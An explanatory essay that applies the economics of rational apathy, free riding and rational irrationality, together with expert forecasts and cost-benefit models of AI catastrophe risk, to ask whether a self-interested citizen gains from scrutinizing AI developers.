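# Does a small chance of AI catastrophe make it rational for citizens to scrutinize AI developers?

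## What rational apathy means and how it was carried from shareholders to citizens

Rational apathy is the choice not to monitor an institution or help govern it because the likely benefit of one's own effort is too small to justify it. Economists and lawyers developed the idea to explain why voters know little about politics and why small shareholders throw away their ballots unread. The same reasoning extends to citizens and the companies that build artificial intelligence. Suppose a citizen believes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and she is deciding whether to spend ten hours reading about what the developers do, comparing candidates and writing to her legislator. She would die in the catastrophe, but her ten hours will almost certainly have little effect on its probability. Does the size of the possible loss give her a good reason to spend the hours anyway?

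Her ten hours are an example of scrutiny, a citizen's effort to learn what AI developers do and to act on it by voting, writing to a legislator, donating or protesting. The part of rational apathy that concerns learning is called rational ignorance, which means not informing oneself because the knowledge would change too little. Someone can be informed and still apathetic. An engineer who reads about AI every evening for pleasure, but never writes a letter or goes to a meeting, may be rational both in reading and in not acting.

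### Voters and large groups

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that a rational person seeks out political information only while the next piece is worth more than the time and effort it takes to get. People pick up some information without trying, in small talk or on the car radio, but learning more takes time. For a voter, the information is worth what he gains by voting "correctly", that is, for the party that would in fact serve him best. He gains nothing unless his single vote decides the election, because otherwise the same party takes office whatever he does. Downs granted that one vote could decide an election, but he thought the chance so small in a large electorate that learning more isn't worth even a trivial effort.

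Downs wrote in the article that the return from voting correctly stays negligible "no matter how tremendous a loss" the voter would suffer under the wrong party. This would rule out the argument that a catastrophe gives everyone too much to lose, but his reasoning does not support so strong a claim. A tiny probability multiplied by a loss is tiny only if the loss is not large enough to offset the probability. Downs had in mind the benefits people get from ordinary government policy, which vary within limits for most voters. Whether his conclusion holds when voters could lose their lives depends on the probability and the size of the loss, so it has to be calculated.

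Downs thought it rational for some citizens to be informed. Some enjoy politics, some expect a very close election, some want to sway other people's votes, and some lobby the government on a particular policy. Lobbying takes expert knowledge, so few people do it on any one subject, and each can therefore count on having some effect. The people who can best afford to lobby are those whose income comes from that subject area. Downs inferred that democratic governments tend to favor producers over consumers, even though consumers outnumber them. An AI developer is a producer in this sense because most of its income depends on a few rules, while for most citizens AI is one of dozens of concerns.

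Nearly everyone might gain from a well-informed electorate, yet nobody has a reason to help create one. In a passage from Downs's book of the same year, which DBx (2017) reproduces on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, the single vote is "lost in a sea of other votes", and the voter shirks his share of the work of creating an informed public. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, built a general theory on this point. He defined a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member has it. National defence is the standard example. Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily contribute to such a good, even if they all want it and agree on how to get it. They contribute only if someone compels them or offers them a separate reward. His strongest evidence is that no major state in modern history has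 supported itself through voluntary contributions, despite patriotism, a shared culture and the value of law and order.

Members have less incentive to act for a group as it grows. Olson's dictionary article *collective action* (2008) explains that in a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group, and in a group of a million each gets a millionth. Large organisations that last have usually found what he called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. A trade union can make membership a condition of employment, and a medical association can offer its members journals and insurance. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson did allow, however, that altruists might act for their group, though he thought this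 seldom mattered in practice.

Free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving the work to others, differs slightly from apathy. A rationally apathetic person may expect no one to do the work and still do nothing, because one person's effort could not secure the benefit. Downs described both situations. A voter gets good policies without studying if most others are well informed, and he cannot get them by studying alone if nobody else is. In either case, studying takes his time and leaves the result unchanged.

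### The shareholder version

Small shareholders are in much the same position as voters, a comparison Olson himself drew. Someone who owns a tiny fraction of a large company has no incentive to challenge even inept or corrupt managers, because the challenge will probably fail and, if it succeeds, other people will get most of the gains.

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had already described shareholders' passivity in 1932. According to the legal scholar Sarah Haan, they thought it blameworthy but inevitable once ownership and control had separated. Decades later, the law-and-economics movement stopped treating the passivity as blameworthy and renamed it rational apathy. Corporate lawyers associate the phrase with *Vote Buying and Corporate Law* (Clark, 1979). In *Voting in Corporate Law*, Easterbrook and Fischel (1983) concluded from this apathy that voting would rarely have any function except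 in extreme cases, and that its main use is to give control to whoever buys enough shares. Haan disputes the idea that shareholders are naturally passive.

The legal reference site FindLaw gives the example of a shareholder who owns one hundredth of one percent of a company. New managers would be worth 10 million dollars to the company, and so 1,000 dollars to her. Soliciting the other shareholders' votes would cost her 100,000 dollars. Unless the company reimbursed her, she would lose 99,000 dollars even if she won, while the other shareholders would gain a total of 9,999,000 dollars without paying anything.

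Suppose one of those other owners, with a holding of the same size, receives the rival campaign letters in the post. Reading them would take an evening she values at 50 dollars and would change her vote from the wrong side to the right one. Her vote would then be worth 1,000 dollars to her if it decided the contest and nothing otherwise, so reading the letters is worthwhile only if the chance of deciding is above 5 percent. If that chance is one in 10,000, the expected benefit of reading them is ten cents.

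Black (1990), in *Shareholder Passivity Reexamined*, accepted that many small owners will stay uninformed and showed that the reasoning weakens quickly as holdings grow. His model multiplies four quantities:

- the chance that learning more will change the shareholder's vote,
- the chance that this vote will change the outcome,
- the difference the outcome makes to the value of the firm,
- the fraction of the firm that the shareholder owns.

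Becoming informed is worthwhile for a shareholder when the chance of deciding the vote, multiplied by the shareholder's part of the gain, is worth more than the effort of learning. A larger holding brings both more votes and a larger part of the gain, so the incentive grows roughly with the square of the holding. The owner of 100 shares has about 10,000 times the incentive of someone who owns one.

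Black considered a fund with 25 billion dollars in shares. He supposed that staggered boards, whose directors come up for election in different years, cut a company's value by 1 percent, and that 80 percent of companies would adopt them if shareholders paid no attention. The fund would then stand to lose 200 million dollars. If its vote had even a one in 10,000 chance of changing the outcome, that chance would be worth 20,000 dollars, more than the few thousand the fund would spend learning about the issue. Black thus treated apathy as the result of a calculation that differs between shareholders, rather than as a fixed trait.

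Black also doubted that all small owners are apathetic. He cited estimates from 1988 in which support among individual outside shareholders for three kinds of management proposal ranged from 53 to 61 percent. He took the differences as a sign that some of them had made informed judgments, perhaps because they enjoy voting or believe that their vote counts. An eight-point spread is weak evidence for that, but it doesn't fit well with a rule of always voting with management.

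### From shareholders to citizens

Much of this applies to citizens watching AI developers. The people who would benefit from better-run AI companies are many and scattered, each has very little influence on any decision, and learning enough to judge the companies takes time. The companies also know far more about their own work than outsiders do. According to Black, corporate managers have a further advantage because they fight shareholder campaigns with the company's money, while challengers spend their own. A developer opposing a new law has a similar advantage. Citizens also have less direct influence than shareholders, who vote on the directors themselves. Most citizens can only vote for legislators, who may or may not pass rules, which the developers may or may not follow.

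One difference between shareholders and citizens is that shareholders can limit their exposure. A shareholder who distrusts the managers can sell, which Easterbrook and Fischel considered the real safeguard. *Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (2023) quotes a passage in which they held that the stock market, not voting, protects shareholders' interests. A shareholder can also spread her savings over many companies, so that no single failure ruins her, and at worst she loses what she invested. A citizen facing a global catastrophe has none of these protections. If she cancels her subscription to a chatbot or sells her shares in its maker, she remains exactly as exposed as before. Knowledge is also less useful to her. Black pointed out that an investor who studies a company's governance can profit by trading on what he learns, whether or not his vote counts, but no trade would protect a citizen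 from human extinction.

The citizen's gain from success also differs from the shareholder's, because it does not shrink as more people share it. In the example, a gain of ten million dollars spread over all of a company's shares gives the small owner 1,000 dollars, and each share would bring less if there were more of them. But if humanity avoids extinction, each person keeps her whole life, however many others keep theirs. Economists call this jointness of supply, and Olson noted that shared goods have it to very different degrees. His remark that each member of a group of a million gets a millionth of the benefit therefore does not hold for preventing a catastrophe. A large population still weakens the citizen's motive, but only by reducing her influence.

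All of this makes the citizen's stake larger or harder to escape, but it doesn't give her more power. In Black's model, a shareholder with a larger stake also has more votes, so the incentive rises with the square of the holding. A citizen who comes to believe that AI may kill her has a far larger stake than she thought, but she still has one vote. If her estimate of the danger doubles, her incentive only doubles.

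The shareholders' remedies are also hard to apply to citizens. In Black's day, pension funds already had a legal duty to cast informed votes. Such a duty forces dispersed owners to make an effort that benefits them all. Downs thought a similar duty would be unworkable for citizens, because no one can agree on how much each should know or measure whether they know it, and the interference would do more harm than good. Compulsion has had mixed results even among investors. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) describes a system in which intermediaries must cast the votes attached to other people's investments, though they have little incentive to do so. They follow the voting process zealously but are largely indifferent to what the votes decide.

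### The formula and the running numbers

A short inequality captures the citizen's decision. An act of scrutiny is worth its cost to a self-interested person when

**e × p × L > c**

The formula closely resembles Black's. The letter e combines his two chances, that learning changes what a person does and that what she does changes the outcome. The formula also includes p because the catastrophe may never happen, whatever anyone does.

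| Symbol | Meaning | Running value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability of the catastrophe over the period considered | 1 percent |
| L | What one person would lose in it, in money terms | 10 million dollars |
| e | Individual influence: the share of the total risk that one person's act removes on average | In dispute |
| c | Cost of the act to that person, including time spent learning | 300 dollars |

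The cost is ten hours at 30 dollars an hour. L is roughly what United States regulators use as the value of a statistical life, which is a price for small changes in the risk of death. If people will pay about 1,000 dollars to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the implied value is 10 million dollars. This does not mean that anyone would accept certain death for that sum. The figure fits here because a single citizen's act can change her risk only slightly. It covers only her own death, not the deaths of her children or of strangers.

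Multiplying p by L gives the expected stake, here 100,000 dollars, which is the most she could gain if the whole risk disappeared. Her influence, e, is the share of the risk she can expect to remove by acting. Suppose, for illustration, that a letter has one chance in a thousand of bringing about a rule that removes a tenth of the risk. Then e is one in 10,000, and the letter is worth 10 dollars to her. The economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate the stake, while Bryan Caplan, also an economist, has stressed how little one voter can affect. One can accept a large estimate of the stake and still think that one person's influence is tiny.

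With these numbers, the ten hours are worthwhile only if e is above 0.003. The citizen's reading, voting and letter-writing would have to lower the probability of catastrophe, on average, from 1 percent to below 0.997 percent.

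## The case that a small chance of catastrophe gives every citizen a large stake

Most examples of rational apathy involve small sums. The shareholder in FindLaw's example stood to gain 1,000 dollars from better managers, and few people would blame her for ignoring the campaign letters. For a citizen who thinks AI might kill her, the expected stake of 100,000 dollars is a hundred times as large.

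A danger can be worth addressing even if its probability is low. People buy bicycle helmets and smoke alarms to protect themselves against risks far below 1 percent, and they expect higher wages for dangerous work. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from choices like these. Someone who pays to reduce a 1-in-10,000 risk of death but ignores a 1-in-100 risk is inconsistent, unless she thinks she can do nothing about the larger one.

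### Jones's calculation

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at 100,000 dollars a person. That is more than American GDP per head, which is about 85,000 dollars, because the money protects perhaps forty remaining years of life. If the danger falls within the next ten to twenty years, the sum works out at 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Jones adds that this figure must be reduced if the money would remove only part of the risk.

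Jones took the idea from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, largely by limiting their own economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so Jones suggests that spending a similar amount could be worthwhile. He grants that the pandemic was short and that 4 percent may not have been the right amount. The two risks also differ because a person who stayed home in 2020 lowered her own risk at once, whatever her neighbours did, while nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by staying home. The Covid figures are therefore good evidence of how much people value their lives, but weaker evidence that they will overcome rational apathy and pay for protection that everyone shares.

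Jones's model has a single representative person, who stands for the whole population and divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. The catastrophe can happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years. She should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do her as much good in ordinary consumption. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, the rule is

**s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life**

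- Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 percent more on reducing it. Jones's cautious guess is 0.01.
- The size of the risk is 1 percent.
- The value of life is what the rest of a person's life is worth, as a multiple of one year's consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times the American average of 56,000 dollars.

Multiplied together, these give 0.018, so the population should spend about 1.8 percent of its income on reducing the risk.

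Jones then let the returns diminish as spending grows. In his baseline, half of the 1 percent risk cannot be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks from zero to 2 percent, and the best share averaged 8.1 percent.

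All of these results assume that the representative person cares only about her own survival and consumption and gives no weight to people not yet born. When Jones added one future generation the size of the present one, the baseline share rose from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. The model also involves no unbounded losses, which the economist Martin Weitzman made central to the study of catastrophes. Someone who cares nothing about future generations and distrusts arguments from infinite stakes therefore can't reject the basic calculation on those grounds.

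In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is sometimes zero. This happens when the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by what people would pay to eliminate the removable part of the risk, is below one. The product is 3 in the baseline, but it falls to 0.6 if the removable part of the risk is five times smaller or spending is five times less effective, and to 0.3 if the initial risk is only 0.1 percent. Spending nothing was best in 33 percent of the simulations.

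However, the large shares seem inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about 85,000 dollars a person, would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At 10 million dollars a life, that reduction is worth 25,000 dollars a person, so the spending would cost more than it is worth. The problem appears to be the units. In the March 2025 version, Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but compares it with a decade of spending counted as a single year. If the decade counts as ten years, the 3 in his test becomes 0.3 and the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

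This problem doesn't affect the expected stake of 100,000 dollars, which doesn't depend on the model, but it does change how good the available safety measures have to be. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, a population should buy any measure that lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for less than 1,000 dollars a person.

### An ordinary cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley looked for measures that would pass such a test. They started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 5 percent for nuclear war, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 10 percent for AI. The combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if it stays constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion.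 An American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1 percent, roughly ten times her risk of dying in a car accident. For AI alone, the same method gives a risk of a little under 0.6 percent, and so a stake of almost 60,000 dollars.

They then priced a list of government measures, including vaccines and protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and AI safety research. Together the measures would cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years. They judged that the measures would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even with a low value of 7 million dollars per life and a steep discount for delay, the benefit came to 646 billion dollars. Per American, the cost is about 1,200 dollars and the benefit nearly 2,000.

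Shulman and Thornley calculate that people already alive would gain about 80 percent of the American years of life saved, and that this share of the benefit alone exceeds the cost. They make no appeal to future generations, and conclude that even entirely self-interested Americans have reason to hope that their government does more.

This result is favourable because Shulman and Thornley assume that the measures on their list reduce risk more than ten times as cheaply as spending does in Jones's baseline. They defend that assumption only as plausible, asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them this decade. They also allot at most 10 billion dollars to AI safety and governance, and most of the money to defence against pandemics. Their calculation supports spending to prevent catastrophes in general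 better than it supports any particular policy on AI.

### What experts say the probability is

Jones took his evidence on the probability from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median answer was 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one version, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. Disempowered people may still be alive, so these answers somewhat overstate the risk of death.

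*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected in May and June 2026. The institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median forecast was 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the median forecasts for those years were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

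The 1 percent chance used as the example here is therefore near the lower end of these experts' estimates for the next 25 years. The table shows the expected stake at lower and higher probabilities, with L held at 10 million dollars.

| p | Expected stake (pL) | Expert forecasts of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10,000 dollars | 2026 panel, by 2030, slow progress |
| 1 percent | 100,000 dollars | 2026 panel, by 2030 with rapid progress or by 2050 with slow progress |
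| 5 percent | 500,000 dollars | 2026 panel, by 2050, rapid progress; 2023 survey median |
| 10 percent | 1,000,000 dollars | 2026 panel, by 2100, rapid progress |

These stakes assume that the citizen dies if the catastrophe happens. But the 2026 panel estimated the chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die, so her own risk could be as little as a tenth of the forecast, and her stake would be proportionally smaller. Forecasts for 2100 also include decades that most of today's adults will not live to see. And she cannot pay a million dollars she does not have, so the last row is more useful for valuing small changes in risk. If p is 10 percent, removing a thousandth of the risk is worth 1,000 dollars to her.

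The definition of a catastrophe can matter more than the probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* presents a survey of 111 national security experts, which the institute ran with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the announcement of the results, reports that 40 percent of the experts saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. Here a catastrophe meant at least 10 million deaths, about one person in 800, so this is not the risk in the third row of the table. A 5 percent chance of exactly 10 million deaths would give a citizen a stake of only about 600 dollars.

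Some people who build these systems give higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10 percent, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both know the technology well, but people often choose to work on AI safety because they already fear a catastrophe, so safety researchers' estimates are probably higher than those of the field as a whole.

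### Doubts about the estimates

Published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe range from practically zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that many experts give no time frame, that "doom" may mean extinction or only a permanent loss of control, and that nobody has access to an objective probability. Researchers can't estimate the chance from past frequencies because no such catastrophe has happened.

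Critics also object to how surveys ask the question. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) argues that asking people to put a probability on extinction steers them towards extreme outcomes. Shulman and Thornley themselves note that machine learning researchers' answers in an earlier survey were implausibly sensitive to small changes in wording. AI Impacts replies that the 2023 survey got similar answers to four versions of its question. This is a fair reply to the complaint about wording, but all four versions asked about something close to extinction, so the similar answers can't rule out that the subject itself steers people towards extreme outcomes.

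Researchers at University College London avoided this problem by asking a more open question. Their survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggests that most are not concerned about an existential threat, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3 percent named it as their main worry, according to Intelligibberish. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fraud or misinformation, which she considers certain. The expected stake depends on the probability of extinction, not on how it ranks among her worries.

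It isn't clear whose forecasts deserve the most trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared specialists with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The two groups were equally accurate overall on 38 questions from 2022 that had been settled by mid-2025. Both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than specialists, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That is a reason to take forecasts of rapid progress seriously, but it is little evidence about whether rapid progress would kill anyone.

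The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh accepts that nobody can calculate these probabilities as an insurer would. In his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he still argues for cost-benefit analysis, because without it there is no disciplined way to weigh so large a loss. The sceptics' doubts do lower the citizen's stake, but the probability would have to be very low to make that stake small. At 0.1 percent, a tenth of the probability used so far, she still has 10,000 dollars at stake. To reduce that to the shareholder's 1,000 dollars, a sceptic has to defend a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the difficulty of estimating the risk is not evidence for a figure that low.

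Some critics argue that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Scientific American). Their argument concerns what citizens should scrutinize first. If they are right, those harms add to what a citizen has at stake.

The stake also leaves out what a citizen might gain from AI. Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. In earlier work he found that if AI also lowered mortality, people might reasonably accept fairly large risks to get it. A citizen with 100,000 dollars at stake therefore has good reason to want the risk reduced, but not necessarily to want AI slowed down.

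### What a population should pay together

The argument establishes that a population facing a 1 percent risk should be willing to pay a great deal to lower it, provided that someone can offer measures that work, but it doesn't establish the same for one person. Jones's model assumes that everyone spends whatever its representative person spends, and Shulman and Thornley describe what a government should buy with everyone's taxes. Leigh calls survival a global public good and argues that individuals underinvest in it mainly because efforts to protect it benefit society more than the person who makes them. If every American paid $1,200 for the measures on Shulman and Thornley's list, each would get nearly $2,000 worth of safety, but one who paid $1,200 alone would barely reduce her risk of dying.

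## The case that one person's influence is too small for the stake to matter

A large stake gives a citizen a reason to want the risk of catastrophe removed, but her reason to act is only as strong as her action's effect on that risk. A defender of rational apathy can therefore accept all of Jones's estimate, or even a much higher probability of catastrophe, and still think a self-interested citizen should spend her ten hours on something else.

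The economists who developed the theory allowed for very large stakes. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1969 that it is not worthwhile for a voter to acquire information unless his stake is "enormously greater than the cost of information". The economist Gordon Tullock quoted the remark in a 1971 article, which DBx (2017) excerpts on Cafe Hayek. Whether a 1 percent chance of death is a large enough stake depends on how much of the risk the citizen can remove. Her stake of 100,000 dollars is 333 times what her ten hours cost, so she breaks even if she can expect to remove one part in 333 of the risk. If she can expect to remove only one part in 100 million, her stake would have to be 30 billion dollars for the benefit to match the cost.

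### What a selfish citizen needs to break even

One part in 333 is 0.3 percent of the whole risk, which is a lot for one person to remove. If everyone had that much influence and their efforts added up, 334 people could eliminate the danger by working ten hours each.

Suppose instead that e is 1 in 100 million, a figure chosen only for illustration. Her ten hours are then worth a tenth of a cent to her, or about an eighth of a second of her time at 30 dollars an hour. The table shows how little this changes as the catastrophe becomes more likely.

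| p | Expected stake (pL) | Gain from acting if e is 1 in 100 million | Share of the risk she must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10,000 dollars | 0.01 cents | 3 percent |
| 1 percent | 100,000 dollars | 0.1 cents | 0.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 1,000,000 dollars | 1 cent | 0.03 percent |
| 100 percent | 10,000,000 dollars | 10 cents | 0.003 percent |

Even if catastrophe were certain, her gain from scrutiny would be ten cents, or twelve seconds' pay. The gain at a 1 percent risk would have to grow 300,000-fold to cover her costs, and raising the risk to certainty multiplies it by only 100. So no new evidence that AI is more dangerous than she thought could justify scrutiny on purely selfish grounds.

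The bottom rows may understate what her life is worth to her, because a person who expects to die soon has less use for her money and would pay more of it for a slightly better chance of survival. In the simplest version, where money is worth nothing to the dead, a 50 percent risk doubles the value of L and a 99 percent risk multiplies it by 100. Even at 99 percent, the ten hours would be worth only about 10 dollars. Someone that pessimistic may also think that nobody can prevent the catastrophe, which would lower her e.

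### Jones's model with one person deciding

Jones built his model to find what a whole population should spend, but his equations also show what one person would spend if she decided alone. In the model the risk falls with total spending, which is the number of people, N, times the amount x that each spends. Call the part of the risk that money can remove R, which is half a percentage point in the baseline. Then

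**risk = unremovable part + R × exp(−αNx)**

Here α measures how effectively a dollar reduces risk, and exp is the exponential function, so each extra dollar removes slightly less risk than the one before.

If v is what the rest of a person's life is worth in today's consumption, Jones shows that a planner who sets x for everyone should raise it until

**exp(αNx) = αN × R × v**

N appears on the right because the planner changes everyone's spending at once. Raising x by one dollar raises total spending by N dollars, and each person benefits from the safety that all N dollars buy.

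The lone citizen takes other people's total spending, S, as given. When she spends another dollar, the total rises by one dollar, so her condition is

**exp(α(S + x)) = α × R × v**

Her condition has no N on the right-hand side, so her return on a dollar is the planner's return divided by N. The left-hand side of either condition is always at least 1, so the best amount to spend is zero when the right-hand side is below 1.

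At Jones's baseline values, αN is 6.93 and R × v is 0.6, so their product is about 4.2. (The 3 in his test for zero spending comes from a rougher approximation of the same product.) If everyone spends a first dollar, each person gets back safety worth about 4 dollars, but someone who spends it alone gets back about 4 dollars divided by the number of people, N. Among 340 million Americans, that is roughly a millionth of a cent. Even in a group of five, with money as effective relative to their combined income, a person spending alone would get back less than she put in. Correcting the problem with Jones's units reduces the return when everyone spends from 4 dollars to about 40 cents, and a lone spender's return is still that amount divided by N.

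The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes contributors who may receive only a vanishingly small share of what they add to a shared good. A citizen facing a risk of extinction instead gets the full benefit of any reduction in that risk, but her hundred dollars is almost nothing compared with what a country would have to spend to achieve one.

In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP, or $100 billion, on reducing the risk. That is about $300 per person, the same as the cost of the citizen's ten hours. By his model, each American would get back safety worth about $1,200, or about $120 after correcting the units. If only one American paid the $300, that person would get back less than a thousandth of a cent.

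Self-interested people in Jones's model would therefore spend nothing, even if they would all be better off spending together. Jones thinks the outcome will almost certainly be inefficient without intervention, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) adds that free riding would threaten a joint effort on AI safety even after it had started, and suggests rewarding those who contribute and penalizing those who don't.

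In this version of the model, the lone spender is a donor who can add only her own money. A voter who tipped an election towards a national safety programme would also commit everyone else's money, so N would return to the calculation. She would still have to multiply the benefit by her chance of tipping the election.

### Why a person might prefer a comfortable mistake

The economist Bryan Caplan has applied the same reasoning to what people believe, starting from ordinary rational ignorance. He observes in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, a set of encyclopedia entries, that a person who voted at random could still live in comfort, while a person who shopped at random could not.

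American voters know little about politics. In figures from 1996 that Caplan cites, 46 percent of adults could name their member of Congress and 30 percent knew that House members serve two-year terms. Their ignorance might do no harm if their mistakes were random. Suppose 90 percent of voters choose by tossing a coin and 10 percent are well informed. In a large electorate the coin-tossers split almost evenly, so the candidate most of the informed voters prefer will win.

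Caplan thinks this hope fails because voters' mistakes tend to lean the same way. Many voters are also very sure of their opinions on subjects they know little about, whereas mere ignorance ought to leave them open-minded. He explains both facts with the theory of "rational irrationality" he set out in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001). People enjoy some beliefs more than others, and they believe what they enjoy when a mistake would do them little harm. Unlike rationally ignorant people, who stop looking for the truth because the search is tiring, rationally irrational people avoid the truth.

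In his example, tariffs would make every voter 1,000 dollars worse off, but believing in them gives each voter 10 dollars' worth of satisfaction. A voter gains on balance from the belief as long as their chance of deciding the election is below 1 percent. Everyone may then vote for the tariffs and end up 990 dollars worse off on balance.

The figures for AI are more lopsided. Suppose a citizen gets 10 dollars' worth of comfort from believing that the developers have the danger under control. If she is wrong, and her mistake keeps her from an action with an influence of 1 in 100 million, it costs her a tenth of a cent. Her expected stake would have to exceed a billion dollars before the comfort cost more than it was worth. The same goes for someone who finds it exciting to believe that AI will certainly kill everyone. Caplan's theory therefore predicts that people's beliefs about AI will be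 unreliable, but not that they will be complacent.

The theory also explains why a large stake may fail to influence even people who vote anyway. Suppose one candidate would remove a tenth of the AI risk, a reduction worth 10,000 dollars to a particular voter, and the other would add 5,000 dollars to the value of her shares. Her vote has the same small chance of bringing about either result, so she should vote for safety however small that chance is. But if she dislikes thinking about extinction, voting for the other candidate spares her that discomfort whoever wins. This small, certain benefit can outweigh the 10,000 dollars, because she has to multiply the 10,000 by her chance of deciding the election.

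Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, illustrates the theory with cases in which people became more careful when mistakes would have worse consequences. Stalin let a quack, Trofim Lysenko, take over Soviet biology for ideological reasons, and agriculture suffered. When ideologues attacked modern physics in the same way, the conference that was to launch their campaign was cancelled, probably on Stalin's orders, because he wanted an atomic bomb. People who are sure that poverty in the Third World will get worse often reconsider when offered a bet at long odds. Caplan selected these examples to fit the theory, and he admits that such examples prove nothing.

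Paulson (2023), in *The very idea of rational irrationality*, objects that the theory is incoherent. He compares it to a puzzle in which someone offers you a fortune if, tonight, you intend to spend tomorrow ill for a day by drinking a toxin. You get the money for the intention alone, so tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this, you can't sincerely intend to. Paulson thinks a belief about policy involves a similar commitment. Believing that a policy is best means favouring it, so a voter can't choose the belief because it comforts her while regarding the policy as bad for her. She would lose a belief adopted for comfort once she noticed why she held it.

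Caplan answers that people make the trade-off tacitly, much as a driver starts a car without thinking through the steps. Paulson replies that this doesn't help, because Caplan claims the behaviour is truly rational, and rational behaviour should still make sense to a person who understands it. This is a serious objection to calling the behaviour rational, but a weaker one to the claim that people behave this way, since the same voters do seem to reason more carefully about their jobs and houses than about tariffs. The objection doesn't apply to rational apathy. A citizen can say openly that she hasn't studied AI because doing so would change nothing, and still think so after reflection.

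### People who work on AI

Some people have more influence than the ordinary citizen. Suppose an engineer's work at an AI developer raises the chance of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. For her, the added risk of death is equivalent to losing 100 dollars, which is 100,000 times what the ordinary citizen gains from ten hours of scrutiny. That is still trivial compared with her salary, so she will keep the job if she considers only herself. She also has a stronger motive than most people to believe the work is safe, because doubts would make her enjoy it less.

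In a world of eight billion people, the same work would cause 80,000 deaths on average. Caplan uses air pollution to illustrate this gap between personal and total harm. A driver's exhaust may do a tenth of a cent of harm to her and the same to each of 999,999 strangers. She loses almost nothing, but the total harm is $1,000. Neither the engineer nor the driver makes a mistake from a selfish point of view, but if everyone in their position does the same, everyone is worse off.

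An official or executive who could remove 1 percent of the total risk passes the citizen's test. Ten hours of study would be worth 1,000 dollars to her and cost 300, or somewhat more if her time is expensive. For people like her, ignorance about AI risk is not rational even on selfish grounds. (How many people have that much influence is a separate question.)

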